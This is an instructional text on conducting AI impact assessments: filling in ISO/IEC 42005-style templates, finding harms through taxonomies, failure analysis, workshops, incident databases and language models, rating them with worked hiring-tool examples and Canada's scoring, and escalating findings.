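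ISO/IEC 42005 has separate headings for the algorithms and models an organisation uses and for how they were developed. A company that builds on a supplier's model can use the second heading to list what it doesn't know about the model's development. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 42001 includes security threats and the way the system presents its outputs among the design choices, along with the learning method. Presentation can matter as much to a patient as the choice of algorithm, because a ward manager who sees "4 days" will plan differently from one who sees "3 to 9 days". Whitman and colleagues wrote that GovGPT ran on "OpenAI's current large language model" but gave no version number, so nobody could later work out which model they had assessed.

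The deployment environment covers the places and languages in which people will use the system, and the conditions that could make it perform badly, such as background noise for speech recognition. The GovGPT team ticked "simple environment", which the template illustrates with a controlled research setting. A public chatbot, to which anyone can type anything, seems closer to the template's example of a complex environment, a social media platform. The team also rated the chatbot's task as moderately complex, although the template's example of a complex task is writing prose in response to users' prompts. The list of supported languages in the fairness section still contained the placeholder "[INSERT]". An organisation can make tick-boxes more reliable by requiring a one-sentence reason for each tick.

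Interested parties are the people and organisations that can affect a decision about the system, are affected by it, or believe they are. Microsoft divides them into direct and indirect stakeholders, following Value Sensitive Design, a method for bringing human values into technical work. For the hospital system, the team will easily think of ward managers and patients, but might forget the patient whose operation depends on someone else's bed becoming free, or the daughter who has to take time off work when her father comes home early. Each group should be specific enough that the team could find and phone one of its members, so "users, customers and society" is too vague. ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for attention to groups that need particular protection, such as children, older people, disabled people and workers.

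The next step is to list benefits and harms. Microsoft's template has a table of them for each intended use, with a row for each stakeholder. A useful entry describes a specific sequence of events that someone could check, such as "A patient who lives alone goes home on day four because the system predicted four days and the ward needs the bed, and then falls." An entry such as "potential bias" gives the team nothing to test or fix. Benefits need the same detail, including who gets them. The table should make it plain when the hospital gets "greater efficiency" and the patient gets the harm, such as a fall.

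The document should describe what happens to people when the system is wrong or unavailable. As at triage, a promise of human oversight is an adequate answer only if it specifies who will check, how much time they will have and what they could notice.

Each measure should address a particular harm and have an owner, a date and a test of whether it worked. Whitman and colleagues wrote that biases GovGPT might pick up from government websites "will be approached as opportunities for learning and improving the sources." That is too vague for anyone to check later whether it happened.

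### What a better template can do

A template can prompt some of the missing detail. Bogucka and colleagues designed one with the kinds of people who would have to use it. They began with two compliance experts, then held half-hour individual sessions with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts, revising the template after each of four rounds. Practitioners found it hard to imagine harms when the template listed them under organisations, individuals, groups and societies, as laws and standards tend to. So the researchers grouped risks by whether they came from the system's capabilities, from people's interaction with it or from its wider effects on society.

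They tested the result by using it to report on a real app that supports people in meetings. Eight other practitioners from the same company and five compliance experts compared this report with a plainer one covering intended use, risks and mitigations. The participants rated the new report as more complete and broader in scope, and found both reports easy to use.

This is modest evidence. The study showed which layout participants preferred, because they rated finished reports with largely the same content. It didn't test whether a team using the new template would find more harms. The participants were also familiar with AI regulation, unlike many engineers who will have to fill in a form. Some of them saw the limits, and one compliance expert thought the biggest challenge was making sure teams had the skills to complete an assessment.

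### Who should fill it in

The people building the system should draft the entries on data, models and functions, because they know the answers. Other people should help list the harms. Bogucka and colleagues warn that staff may be afraid to report negative impacts, which makes problems look smaller than they are. Engineers may also be unfamiliar with the setting where the system will be used. For example, they may never have seen a hospital discharge a patient.

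Microsoft's guide assigns the entries on uses, stakeholders, fairness, adverse impacts and mitigations to group work. Someone who doesn't report to the product's manager could lead those sessions. The group should include someone whose work the system will change and someone who reads complaints. People working in security and AI governance, technical solutions and business analysis wrote the GovGPT assessment, and the head of AI and a senior lawyer who was also the privacy officer reviewed it. These were sensible choices, but probably none of them worked daily with people who had trouble claiming a benefit.

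The standards differ on whom to consult outside the team. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 suggests consulting experts "where necessary" and gives researchers, subject specialists and users as examples. Patients in the hospital example fit none of these, because the system's users are the staff. The law firm CMS's summary, *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, describes a wider consultation under the newer standard that includes people the system affects directly or indirectly, including vulnerable groups. The wider list is better, because the people subject to a system often have no other way to influence it.

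### Working through a list of harms

Many teams will start with a taxonomy, a list of harms sorted into categories. They can put the affected groups down the side of a table and the categories across the top. In each cell, they write how that kind of harm could happen to that group, or why it couldn't.

The choice of list affects what they find. CMS describes the taxonomy in ISO/IEC 42005 as a set of objectives, such as fairness, transparency and privacy. Objectives are convenient for engineers, but "transparency" is a property of a system and doesn't tell anyone what happens to a person. Renee Shelby and colleagues published a taxonomy in 2023 that starts from the harm itself:

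- allocative harms, when people lose opportunities or resources
- quality-of-service harms, when a system works worse for some people
- interpersonal harms, such as a loss of privacy or control
- representational harms, when a system stereotypes, demeans or erases a group
- social system harms, such as deeper inequality or damage to the environment.

*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) combined this taxonomy with five sources of bias in AI systems, such as unrepresentative data or a poor stand-in for what the developers want to measure. A language model suggested stakeholders for a medical diagnosis system and a hiring system, and the researchers narrowed each list to four. The model also wrote a short scenario for each kind of bias. After an hour's lecture, 251 students each read two scenarios and chose up to two harms that a stakeholder might suffer. ChatGPT answered the same questions,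 and the researchers tabulated the most common answers by stakeholder and bias.

The answers depended on the setting. For patients, worse health and well-being was the most common or joint most common answer for every kind of bias. For job applicants, answers clustered around lost opportunities. The links between particular biases and particular harms are less certain. The evidence that different biases led to different answers was strong in only one of the eight combinations of system and stakeholder, the one concerning groups of patients. Each scenario received only about 16 answers, and the paper gives the number of scenarios as 40 in one place and 15 in another. Most of the students studied technical subjects, and they were imagining the situations of patients, developers and institutions.

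A form can also rule out harms before anyone fills it in. Tantalaki and colleagues left social system harms out of their framework because those harms are hard to trace to particular design decisions. For groups of patients or applicants, they offered only representational harms. A student could therefore have recorded the hospital care algorithm's effect on an individual patient, but not its harm to Black patients as a group. A team using any taxonomy should add a column for harms that fit none of the categories, and ask why if the column stays empty.

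### Tracing failures through the system

A taxonomy can tell a team what kinds of harm to look for, but not how its own system might cause them. Engineers have older methods for that. In failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military introduced in the late 1940s, a team lists each step in a process and works out how it could fail, who would suffer and how anyone would notice. For Microsoft's imaginary hospital, part of the worksheet might look like this:

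| Step | Possible failure | Effect on people | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse enters the type of surgery | The nurse picks a similar operation from a long menu | The patient gets a prediction meant for someone else | The patient is still in bed after the predicted day |
| The model predicts the stay | It predicts too few days for people who live alone | They feel pressure to leave before they can cope | More of them return to hospital, if someone compares the groups |
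| The screen shows the result | It leaves out the uncertainty | The hospital books the bed too early and cancels another patient's operation | Cancellations rise |
| The ward manager allocates the bed | The manager follows the prediction over a doctor's note | A patient moves to an unsuitable ward | The doctor complains |

The worksheet is useful for finding failures that nobody would detect, such as the one in its second row. But it starts with something going wrong, so it can miss harms when every component works as intended. The hospital care algorithm predicted costs well, so a team could have checked every component and found no failure.

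System-theoretic process analysis is better suited to such cases. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for accidents that can happen even when every part works as intended. The analysis has four steps. A team first decides which losses it wants to prevent, such as harm to a patient discharged too soon. It then diagrams who or what controls whom, and what information comes back. Next, for each control action, such as releasing a bed, the team asks when it would be dangerous to take the action, not take it, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. Finally, the team works out why any of these might happen.

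In the hospital, the diagram might show that ward managers act on predictions but only the medical team learns which patients return. A manager could release beds too early for months and never find out. No part of the system has broken, and a more accurate model wouldn't fully solve the problem. The hospital could fix it by sending the readmission figures to ward managers.

This method takes longer and needs someone who knows how the hospital really works. It also depends on the list of losses made in the first step, where teams tend to think of injuries and forget humiliation or the slow loss of nurses' skill in judging when a patient is ready. Both methods can miss harms from people outside the diagram, such as an insurer who gets hold of the predictions.

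### Asking the people affected

Patients may already know about those forgotten losses. Bogucka and colleagues recommend workshops with independent experts and marginalised groups to counter the biases of the staff who fill in the form, though their study didn't test this.

A workshop should take place while the design can still change. The team can recruit through patient groups or unions instead of its own customer list, and should pay people for their time. It helps to show participants an ordinary day with the system instead of a technical diagram. For example, a patient might see a mock-up of the ward manager's screen and hear that the hospital expects to discharge her on Thursday. The team can then ask what she would do if Thursday was too soon, whom she would tell and what problems leaving then would cause her. Microsoft's *Harms modeling* lists useful questions for each group, including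 what its members value and how the technology could hurt them.

Patients and staff should have separate sessions, because few patients will criticise a nurse who is in the room. The team should record participants' objections in their own words and later tell them what it changed, so they know whether anyone listened.

The choice of representatives also matters. GovGPT's developers worked with the Whāriki Māori Business Network, which supplied examples of use, particularly about support and funding for Māori businesses. That was worth doing, but a business network can't be expected to represent a Māori pensioner with a question about housing.

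People are good at describing consequences in their own lives but are less likely to find harms that are visible only in aggregate. No Black patient could have discovered from one hospital visit that an algorithm was underestimating the needs of Black patients in general, and most would not have known that the algorithm existed. Someone has to bring test results for different groups to the workshop, or look for aggregate harms separately.

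### Searching past incidents

An easy way to find possible harms is to study other organisations' mistakes in public collections such as the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A team should search by use, affected group and type of failure, because searching only for its own kind of product will miss similar harms elsewhere. For example, a hospital might learn something about bed predictions from incidents involving software that decides when to end a person's home care. For each relevant case, the team should write down the conditions needed for the same thing to happen with its own system, then check whether they exist.

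*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the three collections and found 9,001 separate incidents since 2016. It then compared the incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to investors. US securities law requires listed companies to publish risks that matter to investors, including those from AI. The study had filings from before and after the event for 1,901 incidents. Language models sorted the incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, and their labels agreed closely with a human's in a check of 100 incidents.

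For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not disclose it in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of social system harms. One of the social system harms dates from November 2024, when independent media outlets in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic after Google changed its search algorithms. Google's parent company had not disclosed this type of risk and did not add it to its next filing.

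Disclosure has improved overall. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in disclosures fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, however, the share was 99% before 2024 and has been 96% since.

The study of these filings shows the danger of starting an assessment from a company's existing list of business risks. Such a list is likely to cover malfunctions fairly well but include almost nothing about harms that cost the company little. The true gap may be wider, because the study counted a general warning about a type of risk as disclosure. Companies write the filings for investors, not as impact assessments, so the study doesn't show that assessors overlook the same harms.

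Incident collections also have gaps. They rely on news coverage, so they over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries and leave out harms that no journalist heard about. Companies rarely fill these gaps, and in this study they reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. A search also finds only harms that have already happened. A search for the hospital care algorithm would probably have found nothing before researchers published their analysis in 2019.

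### Using a language model

A language model can list many harms in seconds, including some that haven't happened yet. But a plain request tends to produce a generic list, which developers may ignore.

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) first spent about 22 hours observing a technology organisation trying to get its staff to practise responsible AI (RAI). The organisation had templates, training and a supportive governance team, but data scientists skipped the sections on fairness or filled in forms afterwards to satisfy clients. One data scientist, when asked about possible concerns, said the project had none.

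The researchers then built a tool to write what they called "sticky stories", meaning short accounts of harm that are specific, severe and surprising. A team can copy most of their method:

1. Give the model a description of the system, its purpose and an example of its use.
2. Fix a list of harm types in advance.
3. Ask for the obvious stakeholders, then for ones that people would overlook.
4. Ask for a story for each pairing of a harm and a stakeholder.
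5. Show the model its own stories and ask for less typical ones.
6. Group similar stories and choose from the smallest groups.
7. Rewrite vague stories until they contain concrete details.

In one of the resulting stories, an AI system learns that hardly anyone uses an office's accessible lift, so it keeps postponing repairs until a disabled employee gets stuck inside.

Across 15 applications, Nahar and colleagues compared 120 of these sticky stories with 120 from a single plain request. A language model judged 100% of the sticky stories concrete and 78% surprising, compared with 2% and 35% of the plain ones. The sticky stories were slightly less often relevant (89% compared with 98%) because some were too dramatic. The researchers used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026, so newer models may need less guidance.

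They also tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI. Each looked for harms in a project of their own, first without help and then with one of the two kinds of story. The group with plain stories spent 8.3 minutes on the second task, up from 7.5 on the first. The group with sticky stories spent 16.6 minutes, up from 5.4. Members of the sticky-story group added an average of 1.38 new categories of harm, compared with 0.31 in the plain-story group. One participant, who worked on code generation, first said that societal harms in that field were very low, and recorded none. After reading the stories, the participant accepted that the tool could work less well on code written by people who didn't use English.

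Practice alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had already done one task. But the study measured effort and variety, not whether the harms were realistic or whether the participants had missed worse ones. Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants, but only nine replied, too few to show whether the stories had a lasting effect.

Neither this study nor *ECHO* compared a model's list with one from experts who know the setting. *ECHO* pooled ChatGPT's answers with the students', so its results don't show how well the two agreed. A model also has only the team's description to work from. If the description leaves out that night staff share a single login, the model's list probably will too.

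A polished list can also discourage thinking. After reading the plain stories, one participant in the study by Nahar and colleagues asked, "So can I just copy and paste it." To avoid this, people should write down their own ideas before they see the model's, then explain how each harm they accept from the model could happen in their system. The final step of the researchers' tool kept only the two most severe stories. That makes sense for catching a busy engineer's attention, but an assessment team should keep the rest, since a less severe harm may be much more common.

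A small team with limited time could start by talking to a few affected people, then trace the system step by step and search for incidents. It can use the taxonomy and the language model last, to check for anything missing. If the team notes which method it used to find each harm, it will learn over several assessments which methods are worth the effort. It should merge duplicates only when the same people suffer in the same way, because a label like "wrong prediction" can cover two different harms. When it rejects a suggestion, it should write a line explaining why, so that a later reviewer can disagree. Each remaining harm becomes a finding to be rated.

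## Rating the harms

A team with thirty findings can't work on all of them at once. Rating them helps the team decide what to fix first, and gives other people a judgement they can dispute. But a December 2025 report by the EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA, found that many people working with high-risk AI could not assess risks to rights systematically. The report drew on interviews with providers, deployers and experts.

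An invented example shows the main difficulties. A large employer uses a tool that scores job applications and rejects those below a threshold. The assessment team finds that the tool may wrongly reject qualified people from a minority group more often than other qualified people, that someone may leak what applicants disclosed about their disabilities, and that the wording of an automatic email irritates applicants.

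### What goes into a rating

Severity is how badly the harm affects a person who suffers it. Engineers can't measure this on test data, so the evidence has to come from applicants, unions, complaints, court cases, and research on what a lost job or a breach of privacy does to someone. The team should consider the people with the most to lose as well as the typical applicant. For example, a rejection that disappoints someone who already has a job may force someone whose visa depends on finding one to leave the country.

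Likelihood only makes sense over a stated period and volume of use. A tool that handles 40,000 applications a year will make an error about four times a year even if that error affects only one application in 10,000. Tests, pilots and logs can supply evidence, but they help less with leaks, for which the team needs a security review and the record of breaches at similar organisations. If nobody has any evidence, the team should write "unknown" rather than "low", because readers could mistake a guess for a result.

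The number of people affected usually comes from business records. The team should keep this number separate from the severity rating. If it combines the two, a serious harm to a small group will get a modest rating, and small groups are often the ones a system harms most.

Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the harm to the person, how fast, and who has to do the work. An employer can correct a wrongful rejection if somebody notices before it fills the job. Nobody can recall leaked medical details. Sending a test complaint through the appeals process and timing it is a good way to get evidence.

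Finally, the team has to break the results down by group to see whether the burden falls on one group. An employer that doesn't know which group each applicant belongs to can ask volunteers for the information, or submit pairs of applications that differ only in a detail such as a name.

Teams commonly turn severity and likelihood into short scales. Each level needs a description, or one assessor's 3 will be another's 2. The team in the example might use these:

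| Level | Severity for the person | Likelihood in a year of use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief annoyance | Below 1% |
| 2 | Loss of time or money that the person can recover | 1% to 10% |
| 3 | Loss of something important, such as a job opportunity | Over 10%, up to 90% |
| 4 | Serious harm that nobody can undo | Over 90%, or already happening |

### From a test result to a harm

A test produces a number such as an error rate, while a finding describes something that happens to a person. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, use ideas from system safety engineering to connect the two. In their scheme, a measure puts a number on some attribute of a component, the number may reveal a hazard, and the hazard can lead to harm. For the screening tool, the chain would be:

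- **Component:** the tool's decisions
- **Attribute:** how wrongful rejections fall across groups
- **Measure:** the share of qualified applicants in each group whom the tool rejects
- **Hazard:** the tool rejects qualified people from one group more often
- **Harm:** a qualified person loses the chance of a job.

The measure also needs a criterion, meaning the result at which the team will say a hazard exists, such as a gap of two percentage points between groups. The team should choose it before running the test, because people who have just seen a gap of five points can usually think of reasons to accept it.

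Published research gives limited help with rating harms. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 papers, mostly from 2017 to 2023, and found explicit criteria for only 27% of the measures. They found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. None of the papers discussed how its proposed measure could support long-term monitoring. A team that borrows a fairness measure will therefore usually have to set the criterion itself and explain why a bad result would mean harm to somebody.

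In the screening example, the least reliable step is deciding who counts as "qualified". If the employer counts people as qualified when they resemble its past hires, the test treats any past prejudice as correct. In a better test, experienced recruiters would judge a random sample of applications, including rejected ones, without seeing the tool's scores.

### A year of applications

Suppose the team has done this and its figures are reliable. The tool screens 40,000 applications a year, each from a different person, and half the applicants are qualified. One tenth of the qualified applicants belong to the minority group.

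| | Qualified applicants | Wrongful rejections | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority group | 2,000 | 240 | 12% |
| Everyone else | 18,000 | 1,260 | 7% |
| Total | 20,000 | 1,500 | 7.5% |

If the tool wrongly rejected qualified members of the minority group at the same 7% rate as everyone else, it would reject 140 of them. The other 100 wrongful rejections result from the group's higher error rate. The overall rate of 7.5% hides this difference almost completely because it is only half a point above the majority's rate. A smaller group would move the overall rate even less.

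The team should report the total number of wrongful rejections as well as the excess. Lowering the minority group's rate to 7% would close the gap but still leave 1,400 wrongful rejections a year, mostly of people in the majority group.

The choice of measure can also make the gap look small. Rismani and colleagues mention a common rule of thumb for disparate impact: the selection rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged one. Among qualified applicants, the tool accepts 88% of the minority group and 93% of everyone else, a ratio of about 95%, so it passes easily. Yet qualified minority applicants are 71% more likely to be wrongly rejected. Both figures are correct, but the 71% figure is closer to the harm in the finding.

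Sample size matters too. If the team had tested only 100 qualified people from the group and found 12 wrongful rejections, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 20%. That range includes the rate for everyone else, so the test couldn't have established a gap. With results for all 2,000, the range narrows to 10.6% to 13.5%.

The team now rates its three findings and, as many organisations do, multiplies severity by likelihood.

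| Finding | Severity | Likelihood | Product | Who bears it | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal rejection | 3 | 4 | 12 | One group, with 100 extra rejections a year | Rarely, once the employer fills the job |
| Leak of disability data | 4 | 1 | 4 | Applicants who disclosed a disability | No |
| Irritating wording | 1 | 4 | 4 | Everyone who gets the email | Little to reverse |

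Unequal rejection comes first, which seems right. But the leak ties with the irritating email, and hardly anyone would consider those two equally important.

The tie comes from treating ranks as quantities. Severity 4 is worse than severity 1, but not necessarily four times worse. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than a minor inconvenience, without agreeing on how much worse. Suppose the team kept its four severity levels in the same order but numbered them 1, 3, 10 and 100. The email would still score 4 and unequal rejection would score 40, but the leak would score 100 and move to the top, even though the harms had not changed.

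Averaging the three products is worse. The mean is 6.7 out of a possible 16, which looks moderate even though one finding scored 12. If the team then found ten trivial harms with a product of 1 each, the average would fall to 2.3, so a more thorough search would make the system look safer.

### Canada's single score

The questionnaire that Canadian federal departments must complete produces one score for a whole system. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its version of May 2026, there are 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The calculation works like this:

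1. Add up the points for risk to get the raw score.
2. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, subtract 15% from the raw score. Otherwise, subtract nothing.
3. Convert the result to a percentage. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), up to 50% is Level II (moderate), up to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

A system with a raw score of 90 is at 53%, or Level III, if the percentage is a share of the 169 available points. With 61 points for mitigation it stays there, because the threshold is 80% of 77, or 61.6. One more mitigation point cuts its score to 76.5, which is 45%, or Level II. The effect is larger near the top of the scale. A system with a raw score of 149, or 88% of the maximum, can drop from Level IV to Level III.

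The level determines what the department must do next, including the type of peer review and how far humans must take part in decisions. In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a system for managing a workload of claims had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score was too low for a deduction, so the final score stayed at 30 and the system was at Level I, the lowest level. At that level, the department needed no peer review and did not have to notify the people affected.

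The deduction is defensible because it rewards departments for planning safeguards early, when they are cheap, and because the Treasury Board Secretariat limits its use. A department that carries out the measures required at its level can't then claim a lower level unless it completes a new assessment with updated information.

However, the deduction applies to the whole score rather than to the harm a safeguard addresses. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. Strong answers on privacy can therefore help offset points a system received for its effect on people's income. Under this formula, the employer in the example could earn credit for protecting disability data and keeping an audit trail while its tool continued to reject 12% of the qualified minority applicants.

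The sum has a similar problem before any deduction. The questions about data carry up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for impact. A system that scored the maximum for impact and the maximum of 8 for the type of decision, but no other points, would reach 36%, or "moderate impact". A real system is unlikely to score like that, but the example shows how much the level depends on other answers, even when the effect on people is severe.

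It is also odd that departments must choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for a question about mitigation, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for a question about risk, it means a department can get a lower score by not finding out the answer.

Canada may fix some of this. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the officials in charge of the assessment call it a work in progress and have changed the scoring formula over the years. Anyone comparing two published scores should check that they come from the same version.

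### A rating for each right

Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), by contrast, gives a system no overall score. The European Commission's research ethics team published this method in May 2026 for people applying for EU research funding and the experts who review their projects. It is advice, not official EU guidance, and is separate from the Commission's draft template for meeting the legal duty under the AI Act. It builds on earlier academic work, including Mantelero's *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), which set out elements for a model template.

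According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the assessor rates each affected right as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely the harm is, how many people it could reach, how grave it would be, and how hard it would be to repair. The assessor doesn't convert the ratings into numbers or average them across rights.

The method would probably rate the screening tool's impact on non-discrimination as high or very high, and rate data protection separately, taking into account how hard a leak is to repair. A good result for one right couldn't offset a bad result for the other. The irritating email would probably be left out because it doesn't affect anyone's rights. That removes clutter, but a team that also wants to track minor harms will need to record them elsewhere.

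Keeping the rights separate also addresses a weakness that Mantelero sees in data protection impact assessments. These assessments cover other rights in principle, but assessors tend to justify their decisions in the language of data protection, so it's hard to see what they thought about equality or health.

Rating harms in words instead of numbers doesn't remove every problem with scores. An assessor still has to combine four judgements into one rating, and two people may do this differently. If three rights are all rated "high", the method doesn't rank them. Each rating also needs a description, whether it is "high" or "3".

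Organisations can try much the same approach with free software. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, released a desktop program on 7 October 2026. The user describes the system, selects the affected rights, and gives four risk ratings for each. After the user enters mitigation measures, the program recalculates the residual risk. It runs entirely on the user's computer, which should help organisations that don't want to share details of an unreleased system. Mantelero led the working group that wrote the underlying Catalan model, and the authority says the model has been applied to four real cases.

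The program ties measures to a particular right, so it avoids Canada's problem of applying a discount across unrelated harms. But APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. An employer could enter "fairness training for recruiters" and lower its rating for discrimination, even if the tool rejects people before a recruiter sees them. The team should lower a rating only when it has evidence that the measure works. For the screening tool, this would mean changing the threshold or the model, running the same test again, and showing that the 12% has come down.

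Organisations also need people who can make these judgements. In an interview with APDCAT, Mantelero said that very few experts know this field well, and suggested that data protection officers could do the work with the right training. This is practical because many organisations already have one, but it carries some risk, since he has himself criticised how data protection assessments treat other rights.

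### Ranking kinds of harm

Canada's questionnaire and the EU research method rate a single system or project. Vei and colleagues instead rank categories of harm across many incidents, to help regulators and organisations decide which categories need attention first. They used 816 expert annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, each recording a category of harm and a group that suffered it. They then ranked nine groups by severity of harm, from artists and content creators (lowest) to the general public (highest).

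For each category, a curve shows how often each group appeared. The area under the curve gives a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the harm falls more often on groups near the top of the order. Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85. Physical and psychological harms both scored 0.73, and financial and business harms scored lowest, at 0.51.

Vei and colleagues designed the score to use only the order of the groups, so that nobody has to decide how much worse one level is than the next. The score doesn't fully avoid that decision, because it averages ranks, which treats every step between them as equal. With nine groups, the area is the average rank of the affected groups minus a half, all divided by nine. For example, a category that harmed only workers, who are fifth in the order, would score 0.5, as would one that split its harm evenly between artists and the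 general public, who are at opposite ends.

The order of the groups can also have a large effect. Swapping up to five random pairs of neighbouring groups hardly changed the ranking of categories, but when the researchers tried the most and least favourable orders, the score for physical harms ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. The order also reflects who suffers a harm, not how badly, so a bruise and a broken back count equally if both happen to a worker. Vei and colleagues describe their order as illustrative and let users choose another, so the 0.85 for political and economic harms shouldn't be taken as a fact about AI.

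A team can't use this score to rate the findings for one system, but it can similarly test its own ranking. It can raise or lower each uncertain rating by one level and see whether the order of its findings changes. If unequal rejection stays first every time, the team doesn't need to debate whether that harm's severity is really 3.

### When to use numbers

Using numbers to rate harms has several advantages. Another team can check a claim that the tool wrongly rejects 12% of one group and 7% of everyone else, but "some disparity" is too vague to check. Numbers also give an organisation with hundreds of systems a way to compare them, and a fixed formula makes it harder for a persuasive manager to get a rating lowered. In Canada, a department whose system scores at Level III must meet certain requirements, whether or not it agrees with the score.

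Teams that score harms may stop at the total. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by ECNL and another human rights organisation, warns against reducing a rights assessment to a checklist. This is even more tempting when the checklist produces a total score, particularly if a team is one point away from an easier set of requirements.

The best approach is probably to count what the team can and use ordered levels for the rest, without doing arithmetic on the levels. The 240 wrongful rejections, the excess of 100 and the two error rates belong in the finding as they are. To combine severity and likelihood, the organisation can draw a grid and decide in advance what each square means. It might decide that severity 4 with likelihood 1 is "high" and severity 1 with likelihood 4 is "low". The leak and the email then no longer tie, and anyone who disagrees can challenge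 a particular square. The grid should fit the criteria the organisation uses for other risks. It can also set the point at which a finding must go to someone more senior.

Assessors often disagree about the ratings themselves, and a grid doesn't settle these disagreements. Vei and colleagues cite research showing that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the severity of the same incident differently. Assessors should therefore rate each finding independently before they discuss it. Suppose a recruiter gives unequal rejection a severity of 2 and someone from an applicants' group gives it a 4. Recording a 3 would reflect neither person's view. The team should discuss the reasons and, if the two still disagree, include both ratings in the finding so that the decision-maker can see them.

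## Escalating findings and deciding whether to proceed

The employer's team has found that its screening tool wrongly rejects 12% of qualified applicants from a minority group and 7% of other qualified applicants. Fixing this could mean retraining the model and missing the launch date, so the team can't decide alone what to do. Escalating the finding means passing it to someone with more authority or independence, who must respond.

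### From the project team to top management

Clause 5.6 of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 advises organisations to assign the responsibilities for an assessment and tell staff who holds them. These responsibilities "can include" establishing approvals and escalations, so an organisation could follow the guidance and still have no escalation path. It would then have to improvise one when it made its first serious finding, quite possibly in the week before a launch.

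The employer might set up a path like this, with time limits in working days:

| Who receives the finding | What they must get | What they can order | Time limit | If someone disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project lead | The finding, its rating and the test results | A fix within the project's budget | 2 days | The assessor takes it to the reviewer |
| Reviewer outside the project | The same papers, the lead's reply and access to the system | More tests, or a hold on the release | 5 days | The lead or the reviewer takes it to the committee |
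| Committee | The original finding, both arguments and the cost of each option | A redesign, limits on use, conditions or a delay | 10 days | Members can record a dissent, and the reviewer can go to top management |
| Top management | Everything above, including the dissents | Any of these, or an end to the project | 5 days | The reviewer can inform the board |

Suppose the reviewer works in compliance and doesn't report to the head of recruitment. She repeats the test on a fresh sample, finds a similar gap and puts the release on hold. The project lead wants to launch on time and proposes that recruiters read every application the tool rejects. If the tool rejects 20,000 applications a year and each takes three minutes to read, this safeguard needs 1,000 hours of recruiters' time. The committee shouldn't count the safeguard when deciding whether to release the tool unless those hours are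 funded.

The committee should read the original finding as well as any slide that summarizes it. People who summarize a finding tend to drop the numbers, so "wrongly rejects 12% of qualified minority applicants" can reach the committee as "some fairness issues, mitigation under way".

The escalation path should also require that, if no one responds to a finding within a set time, the finding moves up a level and the release stays on hold. If silence counts as approval, a busy committee will approve many releases without reading the findings.

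A reviewer who can hold a release may be too cautious, since she doesn't bear the consequences of a delay. The time limits protect the project from this because her hold lasts only until the committee or top management decides.

A finding that goes all the way up this path takes 22 working days, or about a month. That delay is tolerable before launch, but once the tool is running, it would wrongly reject about 125 qualified people in that time. The reviewer therefore also needs the power to suspend a live system on the first day.

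### Thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses

Thresholds should be set in advance so that escalating a finding doesn't depend on the assessor's courage. Clause 5.7 of ISO/IEC 42005 covers these thresholds. According to CMS, organisations should base them on legal requirements, the expectations of interested parties, ethical frameworks and the state of the art. For a sensitive or prohibited use, they should document the next steps, such as escalation or an additional review.

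For a restricted use, the reviewer has to find out which law, policy or contract applies and whether the project complies. A lawyer can often answer that quickly. If the law prohibits the use, no committee can approve it. A sensitive use may not break any rules, so somebody has to weigh the harm it could do. The screening tool is sensitive because it affects who gets a job. It would also be restricted if the supplier's contract prohibited rejecting people automatically.

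The employer could send the committee any finding with a severity of 4, any gap between groups of more than two percentage points, and any system for hiring, pay or dismissal. Systems of this last kind would go to the committee even if the team had found nothing wrong, because the team may not have checked thoroughly.

Teams should compare a finding with the threshold without counting planned safeguards. The committee can look at the plans and judge for itself whether they are enough.

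### Keeping the decision away from the deadline

The project lead knows the system best, so the lead's view deserves close attention, but someone else should make the decision. A person who has promised a launch date, and whose bonus may depend on it, can sincerely come to believe that a five-point gap is tolerable.

The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger is a well-known example. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching the next morning because of the cold. Officials at NASA, Thiokol's customer, were impatient to launch and challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private and reversed it. The shuttle broke up soon after launch, killing all seven astronauts. The presidential commission that investigated found that the officials who made the final decision hadn't known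 about the engineers' original recommendation.

Clause 5.6 of ISO/IEC 42005 advises organisations to consider experience, competence, the relevance of the role and access to information when they assign responsibilities, but it doesn't mention independence.

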